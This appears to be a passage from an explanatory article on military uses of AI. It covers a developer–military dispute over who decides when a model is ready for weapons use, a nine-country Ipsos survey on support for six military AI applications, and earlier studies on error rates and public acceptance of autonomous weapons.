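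Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide when a machine is ready than about which weapons to field now. That decision needs knowledge from both, because a developer knows how its model fails in tests and the armed forces know the mission, the enemy and the alternatives. Neither side named an error rate in its statement at which the restriction should end, or proposed comparing the model with soldiers.

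The exception may also affect fewer weapons than the dispute over it suggests. Drones that now find their own targets mostly use compact vision software, not large general-purpose models like Claude. Larger models are more likely to matter in systems that combine intelligence and propose targets, where a person usually still approves the attack. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions the dispute as a sign of tension between the rules for civilian AI and governments' demand to run their own security policy.

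### Nine thousand people in nine countries

Jungherr and his co-authors studied what the public thinks of military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

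Three of the uses didn't involve killing. They were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

The last of these was the least popular in every country. Support also fell more sharply between supervised and fully autonomous uses when they were lethal than when they were not. Yet the average rating for the autonomous defence system was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 at one point.)

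An average near 4 can mean that most people are undecided, or that strong supporters and strong opponents cancel out. The example was a defensive battlefield system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more resistance from people who oppose lethal autonomy on principle. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

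Respondents' general view of AI was the best predictor of their answers. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much they thought AI benefits society, they rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after adjusting for their other views. Willingness to use military force was the second-best predictor, at 0.17 points.

The survey also measured opposition on principle, by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Across all six uses, this opposition made almost no difference to support. It did predict lower support for the autonomous defence system, but enthusiasm for AI was about four times as strong a predictor. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own country can't go without a dangerous technology,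 though a single survey can't test that explanation.

The survey gave no error rates, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a machine because it made fewer mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues cite research that found some opponents object to machines making the decision at all, while others base their view on the outcomes.

An earlier experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024), tested how far Americans' views of autonomous weapons depended on concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity. Views differed significantly depending on how error-prone people believed the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) found that Americans also became much more willing to use autonomous weapons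 when this would protect American troops.

So at least some Americans appear to accept the reasoning behind the argument from fewer mistakes, even though official rules don't adopt it. But while participants in an experiment can take a stated error rate as fact, voters deciding about a real weapon would have to rely on a figure from an armed force or a manufacturer, and both have an interest in reporting a low one.
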